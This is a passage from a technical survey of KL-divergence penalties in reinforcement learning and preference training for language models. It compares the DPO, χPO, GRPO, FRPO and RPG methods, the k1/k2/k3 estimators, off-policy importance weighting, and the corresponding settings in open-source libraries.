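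The DPO loss can improve while the policy gets worse. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe an update that ranks the pairs in the dataset better but moves probability to bad responses outside it. This update lowers both the loss and the policy's win rate. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss.

Their experiments also give a reason to use regression despite this. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and compared each method's win rate with that expected from its theoretical optimum. On the OpenAssistant dataset, RLHF fell well short, even when exact preference probabilities replaced the learned reward model. DPO came close when β was large, but not when it was small. So an objective with a better optimum may produce a worse policy if it is harder to optimise.

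### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace the coverage problem to the KL divergence itself. Suppose that a reward model, or the reward implied by a DPO policy, has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses. For another policy π, the average size of the error can be as large as

ε√C(π), where C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

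C(π), the *coverage coefficient*, can be large even when the KL is small. For example, if training raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL is only about 0.08, but the coverage coefficient is about 101. Reward errors on the new policy's responses can then be ten times as large as on the reference policy's.

A penalty of βC(π) controls this error directly. The possible gain from exploiting errors, minus the penalty, is at most

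ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β)

for any C. Even a policy that moves far from the data cannot gain more than this from errors in the reward. The KL offers no such bound, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a regression loss, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). Let z = π(y)/π_ref(y). Penalising the chi-square divergence and the KL together gives an optimum that satisfies

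r(y) = β(z + log z) + constant.

The constant cancels between two responses as before, so χPO is DPO with log z replaced by z + log z. The method also clips the difference between the two responses to limit extreme ratios. χPO keeps the KL term because a chi-square penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds.

The additional z term limits how much the policy can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response at most 11 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times.

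Their four-response example shows the effect. The reference policy gives a safe response with probability 1/2, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a bad response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. There is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the resulting policies are as follows.

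| Policy | Safe response | Wrong rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.255 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.201 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.467 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference policy and makes the safe response less likely, although that is the best response in the data. Huang and colleagues link this drop in probability to reports that DPO often makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely. Raising β to 0.2 would bring DPO's reward to 0.416, but they prove with a more complex example that no choice of β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee in general.

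χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy π′ is guaranteed to be at most proportional to √(C(π′)/n), where C(π′) is the coverage coefficient of π′ and n is the number of preference pairs. The data therefore need to cover only π′, whereas DPO's error can depend on the worst-covered policy the network can represent. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on the coverage coefficient, which is unknown.

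Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when β is too small or training goes on too long. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-square term to the KL at the same β. The experiment therefore supports χPO more as protection against a badly chosen β than as a way to improve the policy from a well-tuned run.

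## Whether biased KL gradients harm training

A biased KL gradient can lead training to a different policy from the one the developer asked for, but not necessarily a worse one. The experiments that test this mostly train models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, generating fresh responses for each update and checking the answers with a program. Their results range from no visible difference between estimators to complete collapse of training.

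### Small and large divergences

Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with four responses per gradient estimate. They compared k3 as loss, which follows the forward KL, with the log-ratio gradient that k1 in reward and k2 as loss share. The two methods produced similar curves of training reward against reverse KL at β = 0.001 and at other values of β. k1 as loss, which has no regularising effect on average, reached a given reward only at a larger divergence.

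Tang and Munos suggest that the curves agree because the policy stayed close to the reference policy, where the forward and reverse KL are almost equal. The running example, with a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5), shows how quickly the two gradients separate:

| Policy | Reverse KL | Reverse-KL gradient | Forward-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.005 | 0.0497 | 0.0500 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
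| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 0.045 | 0.490 |

Training code usually computes k3 token by token, so the relevant divergence is between next-token distributions. A whole-response KL of 5, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, is only 0.005 per token, as in the first row. In practice the divergence is spread less evenly, so the two directions of the KL can still differ noticeably at the few tokens where the policy has changed most.

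Tang and Munos tested the high-KL case by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into the 8-billion-parameter one. The token-level log-ratio gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while using token-level k3 as the loss made little progress. The whole-response gradient did better than either, and both the leave-one-out baseline and the cumulative form sped it up further.

The measure favours the log-ratio gradient, because k3 as loss does not target the reverse KL. This probably does not fully explain the log-ratio gradient's advantage, since k3 as loss did reduce the reverse KL in the problem with 100 possible responses, only more slowly. Sampling is probably also a cause, because a student far from its teacher rarely generates the tokens that dominate the k3 gradient.

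Reward training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so it begins in the low-KL regime. Tang and Munos expect that long runs may leave this regime, but they did not test this.

### Penalties that fail outright

Two ways of placing the KL estimator cause worse problems than penalising the wrong divergence. Using k1 as a loss adds only noise to the gradient, and using k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference policy.

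Liu and colleagues tested k1 as loss on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 7,300 mathematics problems, eight responses per prompt and β = 0.5. Over 200 steps, the run was nearly indistinguishable from one without a penalty. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the policy suddenly moved further from the reference policy late in training, although its accuracy stayed about the same. One would expect such drift from zero-mean noise. In the problem with 100 responses, Tang and Munos found that k1 as loss on its own made the KL grow over time.

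Shah and colleagues saw more damage when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. They used five responses per prompt, a limit of 1,024 tokens, a leave-one-out baseline and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 as loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the figure caption lists 0.1 and 1 as the unstable values, but the text lists 0.05 and 0.1 as the stable ones. They agree only that training was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1.

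Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to added variance, which is plausible given the size of the multipliers. With k1 as loss, the update multiplies each response's score by r(y) − b − β. If rewards are 0 or 1, r(y) − b is never more than 1, so at β = 1 no sampled response has a positive multiplier. Each update lowers the probability of even the correct answers it samples. The expected update is still right, but the average over five responses can be far from it.

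Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which rescales the rewards. If half of a group's answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the others −1, and β = 0.5 changes these to 0.5 and −1.5. Correct answers keep a positive multiplier, which may be why the noise did less harm. But Llama was unstable at β = 0.05 and stable at 0.1, so the size of β cannot explain everything, and chance probably played a part.

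k3 in reward led to partial or complete collapse on both models at every β that Shah and colleagues tried. This fits the running example, where k3 in reward makes a response rarer because it has already become rare. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, with four responses per prompt and β = 0.1. Both k1 as loss and k3 in reward tended to hurt performance there as well.

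### k3 as loss against an unbiased gradient

k3 as loss trained stably in the MATH experiments of Shah and colleagues. k1 in reward was also stable and scored higher. The table gives its average relative improvement over k3 as loss, at β = 0.05 for Qwen. The in-domain tests are two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests are college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

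| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 42.5% would count as about 6%. The advantage is consistent across tasks, but the two models differ on whether it is larger on tasks like the training problems or on other tasks, so it is hard to conclude that an unbiased gradient specifically helps a model generalise beyond its training problems.

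Shah and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from k1 itself or from an unbiased gradient. They trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with three unbiased arrangements: k1 in the reward, k1 in both the reward and the loss, and k3 in both. All three outperformed k3 in the loss alone. In domain, k1 in the reward performed best, while k3 in both places performed best out of domain. Using k3 is therefore not harmful as long as the code includes both parts of its gradient.

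However, k1 in reward differs from token-level k3 as loss in two ways. It follows the gradient of the reverse KL instead of the forward KL, and accounts for each token's effect on later divergence. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss makes the same two changes, so these experiments cannot show which change helps.

Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 as losses, which comes closer to isolating the effect of direction. GRPO code normally computes both losses token by token, in which case neither includes divergence at later tokens. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.5 and eight responses per prompt for both. The table gives average scores in percent on mathematics and on general reasoning.

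| Penalty | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 as loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 as loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 as loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k3 as loss scored slightly higher than k2 as loss on all four averages, despite its bias. Liu and colleagues still prefer k2, because it kept the policy closer to the reference policy and gave less variable rewards. But a run that stays closer and scores lower may simply have a stronger penalty. To find out whether k2 is the better penalty, one would have to compare the two at the same divergence.

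### Why equal β does not mean equal regularisation

β multiplies a different quantity under each penalty. Suppose that response A has a reward of 1, response B has a reward of 0, and β = 0.2. The table shows the optimal policy under each direction of the KL, first when the reference policy gives A half the probability and then when it gives A only 0.1%.

| Reference probability of A | Penalty | Optimal probability of A | Reverse KL at the optimum |
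|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Reverse KL | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 50% | Forward KL | 91.0% | 0.39 |
| 0.1% | Reverse KL | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | Forward KL | 80.0% | 5.03 |

The forward KL keeps the policy closer to the reference policy when the better response is already common, but lets it move about ten times as far when that response is rare. The larger movement may explain why k3 as loss allowed more drift than k2 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the models solved few of the harder problems before training.

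The scale of the reward also matters. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that when answers are either right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective for a prompt with success rate p from p to 2 arcsin √p. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. If the KL is a separate loss, the same β is therefore about five times weaker relative to the reward at 1% than at 50%. The leave-one-out baseline of Shah and colleagues does not scale the reward this way.

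Whether the KL term is placed in the reward or the loss also changes the scale of the gradient. k1 in reward can multiply each token's score by the log-ratio of the whole response, while a token-level loss uses only the ratio at that token. If the log-ratios of 500 tokens vary independently and equally, their sum has a standard deviation about 22 times that of one token's log-ratio. Most of the difference is noise, so the average pull towards the reference policy does not grow by the same factor. Even so, the two penalties may need different learning rates.

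β has a different effect when the reference policy moves. With a fixed reference policy, the penalty limits how far the policy can move in total. When the reference is a moving average of the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes, so it can move much further over a long run. In Zhang and Ba's approximate analysis, the gap between the policy and its moving average settles at a level that depends on β, the learning rate and the averaging rate. Their moving reference policy raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%.

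A fair comparison trains each estimator at several values of β, measures the KL of every run the same way, and compares rewards at equal KL. Of the studies discussed here, the MATH experiment by Tang and Munos comes closest to this, and they found little difference. Reporting both directions of the KL would also help, because a penalty tends to look better when the KL is measured in the direction it minimises.

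The advantage that Shah and colleagues found for k1 in reward is hard to interpret without matched runs. Both penalties gave better results at smaller values of β, and 0.05 was the smallest they tried in those runs, so k3 as loss might perform as well at a still smaller β. Their measurements do not rule this out. The forward KL stayed lower with k3 as loss, which could mean that k3 constrained the policy more, or just that k3 as loss minimises the forward KL. Shah and colleagues say that these measurements do not directly explain the difference in performance.

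Unequal regularisation can also explain why two findings about entropy, the variety in the policy's next tokens, seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k1 in reward than with k3 as loss, as expected of the reverse KL. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 than with k3 on their smaller model, even though k2 as loss also follows the reverse KL. At β = 0.5, k2 kept the policy so close to the reference policy that it probably also preserved more of the reference policy's entropy.

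### The search-engine results

Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiments with Qwen2.5-3B look like evidence against unbiased gradients. The table compares the methods by average accuracy, which was 5.9% before training.

| Method | Direction of KL | Includes later divergence | Reference policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | Reverse | Yes | Moving | 10.6% |
| GRPO with k3 | Forward | No | Fixed | 31.2% |
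| GRPO with k3 | Forward | No | Moving | 34.8% |
| GRPO with top-k KL | Reverse | No | Moving | 36.4% |
| GRPO with top-k KL | Forward | No | Moving | 42.3% |

With top-k KL, which is less noisy, forward KL beat reverse KL by 5.9 points. Top-k reverse KL still did slightly better than k3, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' results. Both studies may mean that forward KL is a good penalty but that a single-token k3 estimates its gradient poorly. Some of the top-k forward run's lead may come from its lower learning rate. Adding top-k forward KL to Shah and colleagues' experiments would help separate the effect of KL direction from the effect of noise.

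WARP's low score is the main evidence that counting later divergence harms training. But WARP also averages separately trained policies, which may have contributed to the low score. PPO normally includes later divergence in each token's credit, yet it scored 30.3% on the same task, close to ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the whole-response penalty alone doesn't explain WARP's result. The penalty may also have been too small to do much harm. If WARP used a β near the 0.001 that Zhang and Ba chose for their own method, a response with a log-ratio of 10 would lose only 0.01 of reward.

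Response length could still matter, since the noise of the whole-response gradient grows with each token. k1 in reward worked well in the MATH runs of Shah and colleagues, which were limited to 1,024 tokens. In their program-prediction runs, which allowed 4,096 tokens, some placements hurt performance but k1 in reward did not. A long token limit alone therefore does not make a whole-response penalty fail, although neither set of runs tested responses of tens of thousands of tokens.

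### Putting later divergence back into GRPO

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tests later divergence more directly, because it keeps GRPO and changes how the penalty assigns credit. Its method, FRPO, first computes the usual GRPO advantage A from the rewards alone. It then gives token t the multiplier

A − β Σ_{u≥t} s_u,

where s_u is the log-ratio of token u. The sum is the cumulative form of the whole-response gradient. Training code can compute it with a running total from the end of the response, without a value function or another pass through the model.

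The order of these steps matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both correct, with log-ratios of 1 and 3, and β = 0.001. Subtracting the penalty before normalising gives rewards of 0.999 and 0.997. Their standard deviation is 0.001, so GRPO turns them into advantages of 1 and −1. A right and a wrong answer in a group of two would get the same advantages, and so would these two responses with any other positive β. With a leave-one-out baseline, the advantages would be only 0.002 and −0.002.

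Such groups are common at the start of training on a hard task. If a model answers 6% of questions correctly, on average at least 61% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. The KL penalty would then be the only training signal for most prompts, however small β is.

A similar problem arises at the end of training. At the optimal policy, r(y) − β s(y) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the standard deviation of the penalised rewards shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches that optimum. Dividing by that standard deviation keeps the updates large when they should be getting smaller.

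This probably explains the apparently conflicting results for k1 in reward. Shah and colleagues found it stable with a leave-one-out baseline, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports a collapse when the penalty goes into the reward before GRPO's normalisation.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining reward and penalty before any normalisation, so that β keeps its intended meaning. This holds within one prompt, because dividing by the standard deviation then scales both parts equally. FRPO avoids the amplification, but its effective penalty strength varies with the success rate, as in ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum standard deviation, for example 0.1, as a compromise for groups with nearly equal rewards. For the two correct responses, this would reduce the advantages to 0.01 and −0.01.

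The FRPO experiments cover mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. In the main large-model setting, FRPO improved pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The trained policy also kept higher entropy and stayed closer to the reference policy than in runs with a conventional KL loss.

FRPO did better while drifting less, so a weaker penalty is a less plausible explanation for its result than for k1's gains in reward. The result suggests that penalising a token for later divergence can help in reasoning tasks, where Zhang and Ba concluded that it does not. But higher entropy makes a model's answers more varied, which helps it find a correct one in 16 attempts, so a gain in pass@16 does not imply a similar gain with one attempt.

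### Training without a penalty

Some developers avoid choosing an estimator by dropping the KL penalty. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, is the usual example. According to Shah and colleagues, the argument for dropping the penalty is that the policy can explore more freely and that training needs less memory because it no longer keeps a reference policy.

Several of the experiments support dropping the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% on mathematics without a penalty and about 30% with k2 or k3 as loss. The gap was even larger on general reasoning, but the model scored only 15.4% there before training, so the penalty had little existing skill to protect. The score may have been low because the model often failed to give answers in the required form, and the penalty may have kept it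 from learning that form.

A β of 0.5 is also very strong, 500 times the value that Zhang and Ba used, so the results of Liu and colleagues provide little evidence about a mild penalty. In the program-prediction experiment of Shah and colleagues, which used β = 0.1, the run without a penalty also performed best. On MATH, their scores fell as β rose, which again favours a weak penalty.

Some evidence also supports keeping a KL penalty. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent training from collapsing when they updated all the model's parameters. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilised some runs on responses from older policies. Liu and colleagues point to ProRL, a method for long training runs that uses k2 as loss and periodically resets the reference policy to a more recent one. The resets let the policy keep improving, while the penalty limits how far it moves between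 them.

None of these experiments uses a learned reward model. In preference training, the same drift can lead the policy to responses that the reward model scores wrongly, so a rising reward does not prove that the penalty was unnecessary.

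## Correcting the penalty when responses come from an older model

The experiments in the last section mostly generated fresh responses for each update. Large training runs usually take several gradient steps on each batch, so they are partly off-policy. Numerical differences add to the mismatch between the model that generates the responses and the model being trained, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open-weight language model. The software that generates text is heavily optimised for speed and may differ in detail from the training software, so the same parameters can give a token slightly different probabilities in the two programs.

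Asynchronous generation, where separate machines keep writing responses during training, adds a longer lag. A response may be ten or twenty updates old when training uses it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes off-policy mismatch as unavoidable in modern training.

### The weight missing from GRPO's penalty

Let μ be the policy that generated the responses, and let w = π(y)/μ(y) be the importance weight. GRPO multiplies its reward term by per-token versions of this weight, with clipping, but adds k3 to the loss unweighted. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this omission as a mismatch between GRPO's gradient and its intended objective. Liu and colleagues find that the same omission is common when the KL estimate is a separate loss.

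Without the weight, every KL estimate averages over the older model's distribution μ instead of the current policy's. In the running example, suppose μ was (0.5, 0.5), the same as the reference policy, and the policy has since moved to (0.8, 0.2), a much larger change than real policies make within a batch. The true KL is 0.193, but the unweighted average over the older responses is −0.223 for k1, 0.265 for k2 and 0.339 for k3. A developer who adjusts β according to k1 would be relying on a negative estimate, although KL divergence is never negative.

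Multiplying an estimate by w corrects its average. The gradient needs more care, because w also contains π(y). Its derivative is w ∇log π(y), so for k3, with r = π_ref(y)/π(y),

∇(w k3) = w (r − 1 − log r) ∇log π(y) + w (1 − r) ∇log π(y) = −w log r ∇log π(y).

The average of this expression over the older responses is the reverse-KL gradient. A stop-gradient on the weight leaves only w(1 − r) ∇log π(y), whose average is the forward-KL gradient. The table shows the average gradient of each loss in the example, where the correct reverse-KL gradient is 0.222.

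| Estimate as loss | No weight | Weight with stop-gradient | Weight differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.300 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.414 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.638 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

A developer who wants to penalise the reverse KL should differentiate the importance weight for k1 and k3 but treat it as a constant for k2, because k2's own derivative is already correct on responses sampled from the current model.

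Unweighted k1 has the wrong sign when used as a loss on older responses. Minimising it pushes down the probability of every sampled response. On fresh responses these pushes cancel on average, but older responses over-represent whatever the older policy μ favoured, so the loss moves the current policy further from μ.

When the lag is small, differentiating the weight matters more than its value. If μ were (0.79, 0.21), unweighted k3 would give a gradient of 0.311. This is close to the 0.300 it gives on fresh responses, but 40% above the reverse-KL gradient. A differentiated weight changes the penalty's gradient even when all the weights equal one, which is how K3++ works.

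Liu and colleagues note that putting k1 in the reward avoids the omission, because PPO multiplies the whole advantage, including the penalty, by the weight. Two errors can remain. PPO code usually computes the advantages once per batch, so the log-ratio inside them compares the older policy with the reference policy. In the example, that log-ratio is zero for both responses, so the penalty has no effect until the next batch, however far the policy moves. Also, when clipping stops the update for a token, it removes the penalty's contribution to that update.

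### Token weights and whole-response weights

The derivation above treats a response as a single choice, so w is the product of the weights of all its tokens. Training code normally gives each token only its own weight. Shah and colleagues call this the usual practice for KL in reward and warn that whole-response weights have high variance when responses are long.

A token's own weight corrects for how often the older policy chose that token after a given prefix, but not for how often it produced the prefix. Suppose a response starts with *a* or *b*, and the current and reference policies each choose either one half the time. Their next-token KL is 0.193 after *a* and zero after *b*, so the true KL is 0.5 × 0.193 = 0.096. Now suppose the older policy chose *a* 90% of the time but otherwise matched the current policy. The second token's weight is then always one, so weighting each token only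 by its own weight gives 0.9 × 0.193 = 0.173. Multiplying the second token's estimate by the first token's weight as well, which is 0.5/0.9 for *a*, restores the correct value.

Multiplying the tokens' weights removes this bias but can add much more variance. Suppose the older policy chose between two tokens with equal probability at every position, while the current policy uses 0.55 and 0.45. Each token's weight is 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.01, so if a response has T independent tokens, its weight has a variance of 1.01^T − 1.

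| Tokens | Variance of the weight | Median weight | Older responses worth one fresh response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 0.007 | about 21,000 |

The last column uses the standard rule of thumb of dividing the number of samples by the average squared weight. At 1,000 tokens, only about 5% of the older responses have a weight above one, and a few of them dominate any average. The drift per token matters as much as the length. If the current probabilities were 0.505 and 0.495, the weight of a 1,000-token response would have a variance of only 0.105, the same as for 10 tokens in the table.

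One compromise when estimating the KL's value is to weight each token's log-ratio by the product of the weights up to that token, since the log-ratio doesn't depend on later tokens. This gives low-variance estimates for early tokens, but not for late tokens in a long response. Another option is to exclude responses that have drifted too far. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* does this by applying its limit on policy change to whole responses.

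### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps GRPO but multiplies each token's k3 by that token's importance weight. Its claim that the gradient is unbiased holds only if the product is differentiated. DeepSeek says it made the change because k3 produces huge updates on tokens the policy has made rare, and the noise from these updates builds up, degrades later samples and makes training unstable.

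Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy, 0.01 under the older policy and 0.001 under the current one. The score's coefficient is 1 − r = −99 with unweighted k3 and −w log r = −0.46 with the correction. Most of the reduction in magnitude comes from changing from the forward to the reverse KL, which gives −log r = −4.6. Multiplying by the weight w = 0.1 then gives −0.46.

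DeepSeek calls the corrected gradient unbiased, which is true for the next-token KL at a given prefix. The gradient is still biased for the KL between whole responses, because the prefixes come from the older policy and the loss omits each token's effect on later divergence.

DeepSeek also masks a response, dropping its reward term, if its advantage is negative and the average of log(μ/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. For μ, it uses the probabilities that the generating software returned, so the test covers drift from both policy updates and numerical differences. Code that recomputes the older policy's probabilities with the training software would miss the numerical differences. DeepSeek found that masking stabilised some training runs.

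Top-p sampling causes another mismatch. If at every token the sampler discards options with a combined probability of 5% and rescales the rest, even an unchanged model gets a weight of 0.95 per token. Over 100 tokens, the product of these weights is about 0.006. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler discarded and removes them from the current policy too. The reference policy would need the same treatment for k3 to remain unbiased.

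These measures were part of one training recipe, and DeepSeek does not report a comparison that isolates the effect of the weighted k3. It found that a weak penalty or none can work better in some domains, such as mathematics, so the correction probably matters more in other domains.

### Regularized Policy Gradient

Zhang and colleagues derive the correct weights for several KL penalties in their Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG) framework. In their derivations, the older policy that generated the responses is also the reference policy, so the ratio w = π(y)/μ(y) is both the importance weight and the ratio inside the KL. During training, they replace the older policy with the current one either after a fixed number of steps or when the measured KL passes a target. The code can store the older policy's log-probabilities with the responses instead of keeping a second model in memory.

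They derive a *normalised* and an *unnormalised* form for each direction. The unnormalised KL allows for probabilities that do not sum to one:

UKL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ π_ref(y) − Σ π(y).

The last two sums cancel for ordinary distributions, but their sampled versions do not, and these are the extra terms in k3. When responses come from π, −log r estimates the first sum, r estimates the second, and −1 is the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that k3 is exactly an estimate of the unnormalised KL. It is biased when the sampler discards tokens because the reference policy's probabilities for the remaining tokens sum to less than one.

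The table lists the multiplier of ∇log π(y) in each penalty's gradient. It also gives the resulting estimates for the running example, where μ and the reference policy are both (0.5, 0.5) and w is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

| Penalty | Multiplier | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, normalised | −1 | −0.200 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
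| Forward KL, unnormalised | w − 1 | 0.120 | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.18 |
| Reverse KL, normalised | w(log w + 1) | 0.470 | −0.027 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL, unnormalised | w log w | 0.150 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.07 |

Normalisation does not change the average, because the two forms differ by w ∇log π(y), whose mean over the older responses is zero. The unnormalised forms are less noisy here. They are also exactly zero on every sample when the policy has not moved, while the normalised forms still add noise.

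Large weights can still destabilise training, so RPG clips them. It first combines the reward and the penalty into one advantage, which for the unnormalised reverse KL is r(y) − b − β log w. As in PPO, the update stops once w exceeds 1.28 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if it is negative. The update also stops when w exceeds a separate cap, because a response with a weight of 50 and a negative advantage would otherwise get an update 50 times the normal size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes training more stable but no longer follows the objective strictly.

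They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems for 400 steps, with 16 responses per prompt and β = 0.0001. The table gives each method's highest accuracy on two competitions during training, with a context of 8,000 tokens. RPG used the unnormalised penalties and has two versions. One differentiates the loss fully, and the other applies a stop-gradient to everything that multiplies log π(y). The two versions have the same gradient before clipping.

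| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| DAPO | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| RPG, forward KL | 61.8% | 48.6% |
| RPG, reverse KL | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| RPG with stop-gradient, forward KL | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| RPG with stop-gradient, reverse KL | 57.8% | 52.1% |

The corrected KL weight probably explains little of this improvement. At β = 0.0001, a token with w = 1.28 has a reverse-KL penalty of about 0.00002, while the reward part of the advantage can be close to one. RPG also used DAPO's prompt selection and overlong-answer penalty, which gave it further advantages over GRPO. Compared with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, RPG changed the clipping and added reference updates. A direct test would run GRPO with and without the missing weight and keep everything else the same.

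The gains also varied between tests. With a context of 4,000 tokens, the earlier method REINFORCE++ scored 62.0% on OlympiadBench, and the best version of RPG scored 58.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best version of RPG scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, and the best competing method scored 15.1%. Neither direction of the KL was consistently better.

Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL, its normalisation and the form of the loss as design choices. Tang and Munos explicitly disagree with this framing because they consider using k3 as a loss a bug. The disagreement is narrow, since both groups want the gradient to match a stated objective, but Zhang and colleagues also accept the forward KL as an objective. On fresh responses, k3 as a loss is correct only if the developer chose the forward KL rather than the reverse KL. On older responses, unweighted k3 is an error on either view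 because its gradient matches neither KL. In the example, its gradient is 0.638, compared with 0.300 and 0.222 for the two KLs.

### Training with long lags

Shah and colleagues tested how the usual penalties behave when responses lag the current model by 5, 10 or 20 training steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each run used 16 responses per prompt, a limit of 4,096 tokens, β = 0.005 and up to 350 steps.

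k1 in reward and k3 as loss both trained stably. Runs with k1 as loss, k3 in reward or no penalty were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH with a lag of 10 steps, and k1 in reward scored higher than k3 as loss on every evaluation task.

Asynchronous training was unstable without a penalty, whereas in the on-policy experiments dropping the penalty often improved results. This is probably because a penalty towards a fixed reference policy also keeps the current policy close to its own older copies, so the importance weights stay nearer to one and the reward gradient is less noisy. A KL penalty may therefore be worth using in asynchronous training even when the reward is reliable. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

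A shorter lag gave similar results. Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch by splitting batches of 1,024 into mini-batches of 256. k1 in reward remained stable, while k1 as loss and k3 in reward became more unstable than on fresh responses. The result for k1 as loss is consistent with the running example, where this loss pushes the model away from the older policy.

On data from an older model, neither k1 in the reward nor k3 as a loss gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-response KL, because k1 has only token-level importance weights and k3 has none. The experiments show that both penalties can still work with a long lag, but they did not include the weighted k3 that DeepSeek uses. A comparison with the squared losses that keep the correct optimum off-policy would also be useful.

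### Settings in open-source libraries

The choice of penalty often depends on a library's settings. Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct in 2025 as projects affected by the problems with differentiating KL estimates. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k1 in reward in three other libraries:

| Library | Settings for k1 in reward |
|---|---|
| VeRL | Turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_penalty` to `"kl"` |
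| OpenRLHF | Leave `use_kl_loss` off and set `kl_estimator` to `"k1"` |
| SkyRL | Turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_estimator_type` to `"k1"` |

They also report that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely. Users can select these options, but they may not be the defaults, which can change between releases. A developer in late 2026 should therefore check which KL formula the installed version uses, where it is placed and whether it has an importance weight.

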